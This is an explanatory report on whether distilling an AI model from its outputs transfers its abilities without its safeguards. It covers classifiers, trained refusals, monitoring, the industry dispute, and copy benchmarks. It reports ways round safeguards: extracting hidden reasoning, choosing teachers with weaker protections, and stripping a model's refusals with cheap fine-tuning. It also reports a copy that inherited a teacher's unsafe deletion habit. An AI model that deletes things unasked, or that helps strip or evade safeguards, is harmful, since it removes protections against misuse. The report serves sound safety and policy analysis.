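# Whether copying an AI model from its outputs transfers its abilities without its safeguards

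## Copying a model from its outputs, and what its safeguards are made of

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models, but anyone who can question a model and keep its answers can use them to train another. The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the copy (research papers mostly call it the student or the surrogate). The copier is the person or organisation that does the training. Developers of the most capable models add safeguards against misuse, some of which are not part of the model itself. A copy might therefore gain much of the teacher's ability but little of its restraint, though how far that happens is disputed.

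### One model under two names

In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public. It released the same underlying model, as Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 writes software very well. In Anthropic's launch announcement, the payments company Stripe reported that the model took a day to make a change throughout a codebase of 50 million lines, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Fable 5 does not help with attacks, because separate AI systems called classifiers screen users' requests and send those they detect as being about hacking to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. One outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with none of the tester's harmful single-message requests. Mythos 5 runs without the cyber part of that screening, and Anthropic rates it better at finding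 and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

If a company trains its own middling model on a few hundred thousand of Fable 5's coding answers, the model will probably write better code. It will not have Anthropic's classifiers, which run on Anthropic's side and are not part of the answers. Whether it refuses any requests depends on what the company had already taught it and on whether the answers include refusals.

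It is harder to say whether the copy can hack. When the classifiers work, Opus 4.8 answers Fable 5's questions about hacking, and Anthropic accordingly found that the two perform about equally on cyber tasks. A copier who asked about hacking would therefore mostly collect the weaker model's answers. But the classifiers intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic says that in the rest Fable 5 is effectively as good as Mythos 5. So the copier gets the full-strength model on nearly everything else, including ordinary programming, which is also useful to an attacker.

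The 5.1 versions kept the same split, Axios reported in September in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the model would review code for security flaws but not write exploits.

### Weights, training and the starting model

A language model is a program that reads text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of one), the probability that it comes next. To write an answer, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A very large set of numbers, called the weights, determines the probabilities. Helen Toner, who heads a security-policy research centre at Georgetown University and formerly sat on OpenAI's board, put the file that holds the weights at several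 terabytes for today's leading models in her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Anyone with the file can use all of the model's abilities and change the model at will. Most leading companies therefore keep the file to themselves and let customers send questions and receive answers through an application programming interface, or API. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download, run and alter.

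Developers set the weights in stages. Pretraining adjusts them until the model predicts the next token well across trillions of words of text, and it provides most of the model's knowledge. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. These later stages turn a text predictor into an assistant, and developers usually use them to train in refusals, the habit of declining harmful requests.

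Instead of repeating all this, a copier takes a starting model, either its own or an open-weight one, and trains it further on the teacher's answers. The result is a copy only in a loose sense. It has its own weights, may differ in size, and retains what its starting model learned in pretraining, in which the teacher's owner had no part. It resembles the teacher only in behaviour, and only in what the collected answers cover. Toner told the senators that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale. She described it as mainly a way to produce training data, which a developer can use to speed up or skip some phases of building a model.

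### What the copier sees

How much a copier can learn depends on whether the teacher model provides the full list of probabilities for each answer, only the text, or the text and the working that led to it.

The name and the best-known version of the method come from three Google researchers who had full probabilities to work with. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to move what a large, slow network had learned into a small, fast one. They observed that a network's wrong answers are informative. An image recogniser looking at a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far tinier one to "carrot", and the ratio between the two tells a learner something about how the large network sees the world. Because such small numbers hardly influence training, the method flattens them first. If the network assigns each option i a raw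 score zᵢ, its probability is

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, is normally 1. Take scores of 10 for the BMW, 5 for the truck and 0 for the carrot. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%. At T = 5 they become 67%, 24% and 9%, and the small network now has something to imitate. The authors call these flattened lists soft targets.

On handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller one made 146 when it learned from the correct labels alone, and 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the small network's training material. It still recognised most of the 3s in the test, and after the researchers raised a single number that set its overall bias towards answering "3", it got 98.6% of them right. Its only information about 3s came from the probability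 of "3" that the large network had assigned to other digits.

This matters for safeguards because it means a copy can acquire an ability from material that never displays it. However, the small network was trained on full probabilities, and the researchers used test performance to choose the size of their correction. Digits also have strokes in common, and coding and hacking may or may not overlap in a similar way.

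Hinton and colleagues owned both networks. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues asked what a paying outsider could do. The prediction services they examined, from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML, all returned precise confidence values with each answer, and for simple models those values are enough to recover the model. A logistic regression, which is a basic yes-or-no predictor, computes its confidence p from an input x with d entries by the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)). This rearranges to ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β, a linear equation in the unknown weights w and β. There are d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 random queries are nearly always enough to solve for them. It took the researchers 650 queries and 70 seconds to build an exact equivalent of a digit recogniser they had set up on Amazon's service.

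The obvious defence is to return the answer without the confidence. Tramèr and colleagues tested this defence and, for several kinds of model, could still build copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of possible inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. A modern language model has far too many weights to solve for this way, but withholding the probabilities seems to have a similar effect there, increasing the number of queries needed to copy the model without making copying impossible.

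An outsider normally gets only text from a language model. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) explains that anyone who wanted to imitate ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, could ask it anything but could not see its training data, architecture or next-token probabilities. At each step, a copier learns which token the teacher chose but nothing about the other candidates. The copier fine-tunes the starting model to produce the same text when given the same question.

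The Berkeley team distinguished local imitation, which tries to copy the teacher model on one task, from broad imitation, which tries to copy everything it does. For local imitation, they prompted ChatGPT to turn ten sample questions and answers about Wikipedia facts into 6,000 more. For broad imitation, they gathered roughly 50,000 usable conversations that people had posted on a sharing website, some 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a published research collection, and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They collected this second set without querying ChatGPT themselves, so banning accounts would not have kept the data from them.

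The remaining form of distillation also trains the copy on reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes while working towards an answer. A trace contains the method for solving a hard problem, even though the final answer may be a single line. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, calls traces a prime target for copiers and notes that companies usually obscure them. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report by 许, gives results from tests that Anthropic ran. Copies trained on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and copies trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. Full traces were therefore the better training data, but how much the copies learned from either kind depends on the starting model's score.

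An outsider is limited to text because the company runs the model and decides what the API sends back. LawAI, a legal research institute, observed that distillers receive output any legitimate customer could get, and that their position under trade secret law would change if they could obtain hidden reasoning or token probabilities. The limit is not absolute. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported in September 2026 on operators who had manipulated the company's models to extract what it calls protected reasoning, the working that the final answer leaves out.

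### With permission and without

Distillation is not improper in itself. Google distils its fast, inexpensive Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, Toner noted, and academics distil commercial models for research, which most people in the field accept as long as the result does not compete with the original model. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under a permissive open-source licence. Even *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a warning from the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, calls distillation a legitimate and useful technique.

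Unauthorised distillation, which companies also call adversarial distillation or a distillation attack, is distillation that the teacher's owner forbids. A company that distils its own model can use the teacher's output probabilities and internal states, while an outsider usually has only its text. The company can also reuse the large model's filters and monitoring for the small one, but an outsider has to build them or go without.

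Anthropic has made two different claims about the safeguards of distilled models, and they are easily confused. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it wrote that illicitly distilled models "are unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026), it wrote that such models have in practice come out "without proportionally robust safeguards". Distillation experiments can test the first claim, which is about what copying does to a model, but they can't settle the second, which is about what copiers chose to build and release.

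### What the safeguards consist of

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the protections around GPT-6 Astra as trained refusals, system-wide classifiers, later detection and disruption of abuse, tighter limits for risky accounts, and restricted access to the strongest cyber abilities. Anthropic gives much the same list for Fable 5. A developer can also remove dangerous material from the text before pretraining. Protections trained into the weights, chiefly refusals, are called model-level safeguards, and those that operate around the model are called system-level safeguards.

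| Safeguard | Is it in the weights? | Does it show in the outputs? | Could a copy learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous material removed before training | Yes, as missing knowledge | Only as ignorance or vague answers | No; the copy still knows what its starting model read |
| Trained refusals | Yes | Yes, when a request sets one off | Yes, if the copier trains on them |
| Filters on requests and answers | No | Partly, as a block or a weaker model's answer | Some of the effects, but not the filter |
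| Monitoring and account bans | No | Hardly | No |
| Identity checks and tiered access | No | Only as different treatment of different customers | No |

Refusals are the one safeguard that a copy could acquire more or less intact, because they are text, and a model trained on enough of them can learn to produce them. Even the original model doesn't always refuse when it should. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Someone copying a model may collect few refusals or discard them as useless, and experiments are needed to show whether the copy would still learn to refuse.

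Removing dangerous material before training is an unusual safeguard because it limits what a copier can take. If the teacher never learned a dangerous technique, its answers cannot teach it. But the copier may start with a model that was pretrained on the removed material, and that model will not lose the knowledge just because the teacher's answers leave it out.

A copy trained on a model's answers can pick up traces of its filters, but not the filters themselves. A copy of Fable 5 might learn to answer hacking questions the way Opus 4.8 does, which would be a faint trace of the classifier. It would not learn to screen a conversation for signs of misuse, because a separate system does the screening and customers see its verdicts only indirectly. OpenAI also uses activation classifiers, which read the numbers inside the model while it runs. These are built for a particular network, and another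 network's internal numbers would mean something else.

Monitoring is even less like anything a copy could learn from a model's outputs. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes staff who look for suspicious activity, investigate it, try to work out who is responsible and ban the accounts. The company keeps all traffic for Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days so that it can spot attacks spread over many requests. Identity checks also apply to customers, and determine who may use Mythos 5 or the advanced cyber functions that OpenAI reserves for approved defenders. A copier sees only the answers that its own accounts are entitled to.

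A copier that runs the copy on its own computers and sells access can replace any of the system-level safeguards with its own. If it publishes the weights instead, its filters, monitoring and identity checks don't apply to downloaded copies, and each person who downloads the weights decides whether to add others.

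## Three views on what a copy keeps and what it loses

Nobody in the dispute over copied models denies that filters, monitoring and identity checks stay with the teacher model's owner. People disagree about how much of the teacher's ability reaches the copy, whether the teacher's refusals could have transferred too, and who is to blame when the copy lacks them. Most of the argument concerns a few Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Alibaba, which American developers accuse of copying their models on a large scale.

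### Copies take the abilities and leave the safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum put this view cautiously in February 2026, writing that a copier can reproduce a model's core abilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures". It made a stronger claim about coding, where it wrote that copies keep strong skills but learn little or nothing of the teacher's safety training. That same month, Anthropic thought the safeguards were unlikely to survive copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, states without qualification that the safeguards "do not transfer" when an unauthorised lab distils Claude. In October the company made only the narrower claim about what copiers had released.

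OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* followed on 20 November, with a section headed "Why distillation is a safety issue". According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, OpenAI defines adversarial distillation as building a model of similar ability from another company's outputs without permission, then releasing it without equivalent safeguards. Missing safeguards are part of that definition, so showing that copies usually lack them requires separate evidence.

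The case has five premises, the third of which nobody disputes.

1. A copy gains enough ability to matter for misuse, even in subjects the copier hardly asked about.
2. Copiers ask for useful skills and not for refusals.
3. Nobody can copy system-level safeguards from a model's answers.
4. A copier who saves the cost of developing the abilities also saves the cost of making them safe.
5. Copiers who publish the weights spread the result beyond anyone's control.

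Anthropic supports the first premise by arguing that general reasoning ability affects how well a model does almost any task, so a copy that gains this ability should also improve at tasks the collected answers barely cover. Anthropic says its own research shows that distilling a frontier model can help a copy develop dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the answers contain little about either. It published no scores with that statement.

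OpenAI published test results, which 日本時事新聞 reproduces. The company had a teacher of roughly GPT-6 Astra's ability do programming and defensive security work. It then trained two copies from the same starting model, one on the summaries of the teacher's reasoning that customers can see and the other on the full traces, and gave both a little reinforcement learning. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browser components. With the largest reasoning allowance, about 520,000 tokens, the copy trained on full traces scored 36.0% and the copy trained on summaries scored 26.2%. On a second security test, SEC-bench Pro, they scored 38.4% and 30.6%. With only about 16,000 reasoning tokens, the copy trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, scoring 18.0% to the other's 13.6%.

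OpenAI concluded that enough full traces of permitted work teach skills that go beyond that work. The result fits the first premise fairly well, since the training material was defensive and ExploitBench tests attack skills. But OpenAI compared two copies with each other, so the scores measure how much hiding the traces helps, not how much either copy gained over its starting model.

There is better evidence that copiers seek out skills and avoid refusals. CNAS (2026), a security think tank in Washington, points out that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to ask and how often. Anthropic says the Chinese developer Zhipu turned public lists of software flaws into hacking exercises while preparing its GLM 5.3 model. By Anthropic's account, Zhipu's staff tried to draw cyber skills from Fable 5 but gave up because its safeguards degraded the outputs. They then switched to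 Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. A copier who picks teachers this way will have few refusals in its training data. The episode also shows that a teacher's safeguards can keep some abilities from being copied, a partial exception to the view that copies take the abilities.

People copy models to save time and money, and skipping safety work saves more of both. Anthropic says that copiers get powerful abilities much faster and more cheaply than they could by developing them on their own. The teacher's answers don't contain the testing, filter-building and staffing behind its safeguards. The copier would have to pay for those separately, and may have little commercial reason to.

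In March 2026 Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, extended this argument to the companies that do pay for safeguards. If copiers can strip the protections away, they argue, developers have less reason to invest in them, and the most permissive product may win the customers. They also worry about release decisions, because several developers consider a new model's marginal risk, meaning how much danger it would add to what is already available. If an unprotected copy already helps people find exploitable flaws, an American company could release a model that does the same on the grounds that it adds little danger.

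Anthropic wrote that publishing a copied model's weights multiplies the risk because no single government can then control the spread. Wildeford and Bearman cite an analysis by CSIS, another Washington think tank, which found that Russian military developers were adapting Qwen, DeepSeek and other Chinese open-weight models for use in Ukraine, on computers cut off from outside networks. The example shows that open weights can reach another country's military, but it can't show how much of those models' usefulness came from copying American models.

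### Imitation carries less ability than people fear

Gudibande and colleagues stated an early form of this view in 2023, when they found that their copies had picked up ChatGPT's style far better than its knowledge. Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, defends a milder version. He answered Anthropic's February accusations in his newsletter, Interconnects, with *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. The argument has four premises, and Lambert supplies the first three.

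6. Fitting another model's answers into one's own training is difficult, and can make the copy worse.
7. The best models now depend on large-scale reinforcement learning, for which the copier must generate its own model's attempts on its own computers.
8. The companies accused of copying are capable developers that would have built strong models anyway.
9. If copying adds little ability, it adds little danger, whatever safeguards the copy lacks.

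Lambert says the answers are difficult to use, and that researchers have seen many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. He calls this kind of distillation a research problem because the data interact with the rest of the training in ways that are hard to foresee. Wildeford and Bearman want the government to act, but they also acknowledge that the amount of ability transferred is "unclear and disputed".

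He also argues that a company with many of Claude's answers still needs chips and engineers for reinforcement learning, because most of the computing power goes into producing the model's own attempts at tasks, and another model's attempts can't replace them. That seems right about the attempts, but reinforcement learning also needs tasks and a way to score the results, and a teacher model can provide both. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers against set criteria, and that Zhipu used it to write tasks, solutions and tests. Lambert had noticed the DeepSeek grading but thought it very unlikely that it was used in a live training run, because the access was spread over so many accounts.

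Lambert concedes that quickly distilling data from the leading model can bring "massive performance boosts" in some skills, particularly for a developer that lacks its own full training process for them. He thought Claude's ability to carry out long tasks with software tools was especially worth copying at the time. Buying answers also substitutes for computing power, and he considers it much easier to get round a ban on access to a model than to smuggle in tens of thousands of chips. A student model can even overtake its teacher. By his account, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. He calls Anthropic's concern "very fair" but denies that copying is a crucial factor in what the Chinese companies achieve after pretraining.

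Part of Lambert's case rested on the amount of data copied, which has since grown. In February he judged DeepSeek's share of the copying negligible and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. He thought that was enough to improve a model meaningfully, since one fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3 held 20 billion. In September Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges in under three months to Alibaba alone. At Lambert's rate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, that would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

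Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, reject his conclusion. They wrote in a September advisory that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, not a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it improved their models. The advisory also contains at least one error. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025.

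The weakest part of the argument is the step from ability to danger. Lambert's essay is about competition between American and Chinese developers and does not discuss refusals. If he is right that these companies would have built strong models anyway, then distillation is less to blame for their models' abilities, and copying adds less danger. But the models still have those abilities and may still lack safeguards, so his argument gives much less reason to think the models themselves are less dangerous.

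### Safeguards depend on what the copier chooses

A third view is that many copies do have weak safeguards, but not because of imitation. No one as prominent as Anthropic or Lambert advocates this view, and its parts are scattered across documents written for other purposes, including some by Anthropic.

10. Refusals are text, so a copier who leaves them in the training data can copy them.
11. A copier can also train refusals into the copy afresh and build its own filters, whatever the teacher's answers contained.
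12. Copiers already give their models the kinds of restraint they want.

Gudibande and colleagues found some early evidence that restraint can be copied, since their imitations of ChatGPT wrote less toxic text than the starting models did. Authorised distillation supports the idea that a developer can add safeguards that a copy lacks. When Anthropic distils one Claude model from another, it sells the result with refusals and filters. The comparison is imperfect because an outside copier can't reuse the teacher's filters, but it shows that a distilled model can have safeguards.

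The most telling example comes from Anthropic, which accused DeepSeek of having Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thought the likely purpose was to train DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using Claude to make its own models more restrained on topics it cared about. The same method could presumably train a model to politely refuse to help with nerve agents. The example only illustrates what copiers can do, because Anthropic was guessing at the purpose and Lambert considered this part of DeepSeek's activity minor.

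Anthropic's October claim is compatible with some copiers adding safeguards, and at least one of the accused companies has released a model that refuses some dangerous requests. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* summarises a test from April 2026 in which Yong and colleagues put requests about chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Kimi refused some of them, but fewer than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did. The comparison can't show whether Kimi's refusals came from a teacher model's answers, from Moonshot's own training or from both.

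The same researchers found the best objection to this view. They removed Kimi K2.5's safeguards with about $500 of fine-tuning, and the model seems to have kept nearly all of its abilities. Once a copier publishes the weights, anyone who downloads the model can cheaply reverse the copier's choice about safeguards. The same is true of open-weight models that weren't distilled, so this is an objection to relying on refusals in open models generally. A copier who keeps the weights private and sells access can prevent others from reversing its choice.

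If copying itself destroyed safeguards, preventing copying would be the only way to preserve them. But if copiers simply neglect them, a government could require safeguards of anyone who releases a sufficiently capable model, however the model acquired its abilities.

### Whose interests the safety argument serves

The companies that warn about missing safeguards also stand to lose customers to the copies. Toner (2026) told the senators that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all judged that the copying broke their terms of service because it was meant to train directly competing models. A competitor's copy would have broken those terms even if it were excellent at refusing harmful requests.

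The same documents also appeal to national interest. After discussing bioweapons, Anthropic's February post defends American export controls on chips, arguing that people wrongly take fast Chinese progress as proof that the controls do not work. 日本時事新聞 reports that in November OpenAI backed sanctions and tighter chip controls. Some supporters of government action state these motives openly. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from IAPS, the think tank where Bearman works, warns that distillation could erode America's technological advantage and weaken the commercial incentives to invest in frontier AI.

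Some people also mocked developers for objecting when others trained on their models' outputs, since the developers had trained those models on other people's writing, often without asking. Lichtenberg (2026) covered the February accusations for Fortune in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, under a headline that ended "How the turn tables". A reader commenting on Wildeford and Bearman's essay asked whether to weep or laugh at the sight of "robbers being robbed".

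In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, a later 2026 essay, Lambert objects more specifically to the phrase "distillation attack". He says a few Chinese companies are engaged in jailbreaking or abuse, because they trick models into revealing hidden reasoning and use false identities to get access. In his view, calling that distillation taints a method that nearly everyone in the field uses. Ai2 distilled its Olmo models from a mix of open and closed ones, and much of the training data for Nvidia's Nemotron models came from Chinese open-weight models. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer for OpenAI asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Lambert does not call the safety argument a pretext, and he wants American companies to be able to sell access without leaking their intellectual property.

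What counts as a copy can be hard to define. Lambert describes a developer who uses a GPT model to produce some initial data, trains a small model on them to convert PDFs into clean text, and uses that small model to prepare training data for a third. Under a loosely written law, the third model might count as distilled from GPT. Lambert fears regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules in their own favour, or overreaction. Either could make open-weight models from China legally risky to use, and he expects this to hurt American academics and small companies more than the Chinese developers.

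The companies have answered the charge only indirectly. They agree that distillation is a normal technique but say they object to its covert, unauthorised use. They also deny that they are protecting only their property. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's examples of abilities open to misuse are finding software flaws, which helps attackers as well as defenders, and assisting with biology, which could help someone trying to make a pathogen. In October, Anthropic listed the lack of safeguards first among its reasons for concern. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that foreign actors could reproduce American abilities and deploy them without comparable safeguards.

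A company may sincerely fear an unprotected copy and also want to be rid of a cheap rival. Its commercial interest is a reason to be careful with evidence that only the company can check, though it does not make the company's claims about refusals false. For now, that evidence includes Anthropic's finding that copies gain dangerous abilities from answers about other subjects. Outside researchers can test many of the other claims by distilling an open-weight teacher themselves and testing the copy.

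### Where the views part

Measuring how much ability copying transfers requires comparing the copy with its starting model, and preferably also with the same starting model after equal training on data from other sources. Most of the figures cited in the dispute make neither comparison. Counts of exchanges, for example, measure the copier's effort. Lambert also calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged", large for some skills and small for others, so a modest average gain could hide a large gain in hacking or virology.

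Refusals are easier to study because most starting models already refuse some requests. Training on a teacher's answers could reduce, increase or not affect how often a model refuses. If Anthropic was right in September that safeguards do not transfer, the copy should never refuse dangerous requests more often than its starting model did. If the copier decides whether safeguards transfer, all three outcomes should occur, depending on how many refusals the training data contain. Lambert's argument is about ability, so it is consistent with any of these outcomes.

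A copy may also pick up habits that the copier neither asked for nor can see in the data. In another experiment that Nexairi Mentis summarises, Dang and colleagues (April 2026) distilled a teacher that had an unsafe habit of deleting things. Despite keyword filtering of the training data, the copy deleted things 100% of the time, against 5% for the baseline. If such transfer is common, copiers have less control over what they take than the third view assumes. It would also weaken the claim that copies take only abilities, because a teacher's caution might transfer unrequested too.

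How much a copy adds to the risk of misuse depends on what an attacker could use instead. Someone looking for exploitable software flaws can already download an open-weight model and pay a few hundred dollars to have its refusals removed. The more capable the copy is than that model, the more its missing refusals matter, whether they were lost in training or the copier never tried to include them. Lambert's claim that the Chinese companies would have built strong models anyway suggests another comparison, with the model the same company would have trained without a teacher. If that model would have arrived a few months later with equally weak safeguards, copying mainly brings the danger forward by those months, leaving defenders less time to repair their software.

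## How much ability a copy can take from outputs

In 2023, researchers' copies of ChatGPT sounded like the original but did no better on most tests than the models they were built from. By early 2025, small models trained on another model's reasoning traces were outscoring the previous year's leading chatbots at competition mathematics. Better starting models explain part of this difference, but the traces explain more. Many developers now also add reinforcement learning after the imitation training, which raises scores further.

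### The ChatGPT copies of 2023

Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned three models on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. The models were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion. About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

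On standard tests of general knowledge, programming and factual questions, however, copies trained on the broad collection of conversations did no better than their starting models, and sometimes did worse. Starting from a larger model improved the scores, but training on more of ChatGPT's answers didn't.

The crowd workers had mostly been responding to style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the starting model also did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained copy 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the starting model to 98% for that copy. In one example, a copy explained a machine-learning algorithm with the same kind of overview, list and summary as ChatGPT, but got the substance completely wrong. The team also gave the workers no programming questions, because it doubted they could check the answers,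 so the 70% figure doesn't measure the skills that matter for hacking.

One kind of imitation did work. ChatGPT scored 31 on Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. The LLaMA models scored as follows.

| Starting model | Before imitation | After broad imitation | After targeted imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

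The targeted copies trained only on the 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT made up in the style of the test. This training closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and nearly two-thirds for the larger one.

They probably didn't do this by learning new facts, since 6,000 invented questions can't cover much of what is on the test. Gudibande and colleagues think that light fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use what it already learned in pretraining. The targeted data trained the LLaMA models to answer factual questions in a few correct words, and they had already learned many of the answers. An answer also counts as right only if it exactly matches the expected one, so a copy trained to chat at length will lose points even on facts it has learned. This is probably one reason why broad imitation lowered the scores. The team similarly suspected that the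 conversational training data conflicted with the tests.

Broad imitation requires much more, because to match ChatGPT on everything, the copy would need knowledge that LLaMA never acquired. The team's imitation data was perhaps a thousandth the size of a pretraining dataset. Training a model on answers it has no basis for can even do harm, because the model may learn to guess. The researchers concluded that broad imitation would need a far larger and more varied dataset, closer to the scale of pretraining, and they weren't sure that collecting one was feasible or worthwhile.

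"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" acknowledges that it only trained copies to reproduce ChatGPT's text, which it collected by simple methods, and did not use ChatGPT to guide reinforcement learning. It also notes that imitation should work better when the starting model is closer to the teacher. Developers have since made progress on all of these points.

### The copies of DeepSeek-R1

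In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters that writes out long reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek also fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models, from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, on about 800,000 samples of R1's output. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) note in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that two of these copies had no reinforcement learning, so anything they gained from R1 came from imitating its text.

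DeepSeek published the copies' scores alongside those of other companies' models. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. All scores are percentages for a single attempt at each question.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 copy, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
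| R1 copy, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1 copy, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| R1 copy, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 | 65.0 | 38.9 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 63.6 | 60.0 | 53.8 |

The table leaves out the starting models' scores, so it doesn't show how much each copy improved. The 32-billion-parameter copy can instead be compared with another model that DeepSeek trained from the same starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Base, using only reinforcement learning and none of R1's samples. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, reports that this version scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the copy scored 72.6%. Training on R1's samples therefore raised the score about 26 points more than reinforcement learning did. Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size, QwQ-32B-Preview, scored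 44.0% in DeepSeek's table.

On MATH-500, an easier test of 500 mathematics problems, the 32B copy scored 94.3%, close to the 97.3% that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports for the teacher. But the version trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 91.6%. Since a model can do well on MATH-500 without copying the teacher, a copy that scores close to the teacher there hasn't necessarily taken much ability from it.

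Traces probably help so much because they show the method. The answer to an AIME problem is only a whole number below 1,000, but a copy trains on every token of a trace, so it can learn much more from each problem. The copy also learns to write long workings of its own, so it uses more computation on each question than before. The starting model could already do most of the algebra. The two smallest copies started from Qwen models built specifically for mathematics. A copy that started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 50.4%, five points below the slightly smaller Qwen copy, although both were trained on R1's outputs.

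As in the 2023 results, the scores are uneven across subjects. The smallest copy scored three times as high as GPT-4o in competition mathematics (AIME) but only about half as high in programming. On the science questions (GPQA), where guessing among four options would give 25%, it scored 33.8%. Even the 32B copy, which beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by more than 50 points on AIME, scored below it on GPQA. Science questions depend more on knowledge, and a copy can learn a method from reasoning traces much more easily than it can learn a subject's facts. Part of the AIME gap, however, comes from comparing different kinds of model, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't write long reasoning before answering.

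DeepSeek owned the teacher model and could use its complete reasoning traces, so the R1 copies are close to the best case for a copier at that time.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

After DeepSeek published the copies, other groups trained them further with reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that a program could check. The survey lists the results on AIME 2024. A project called DeepScaleR raised the 1.5B copy's score from 28.9% to 43.1%. Another, Skywork, raised the 7B copy's score from 55.5% to 69.8%, level with DeepSeek's 14B copy, and the 32B copy's from 72.6% to 79.7%.

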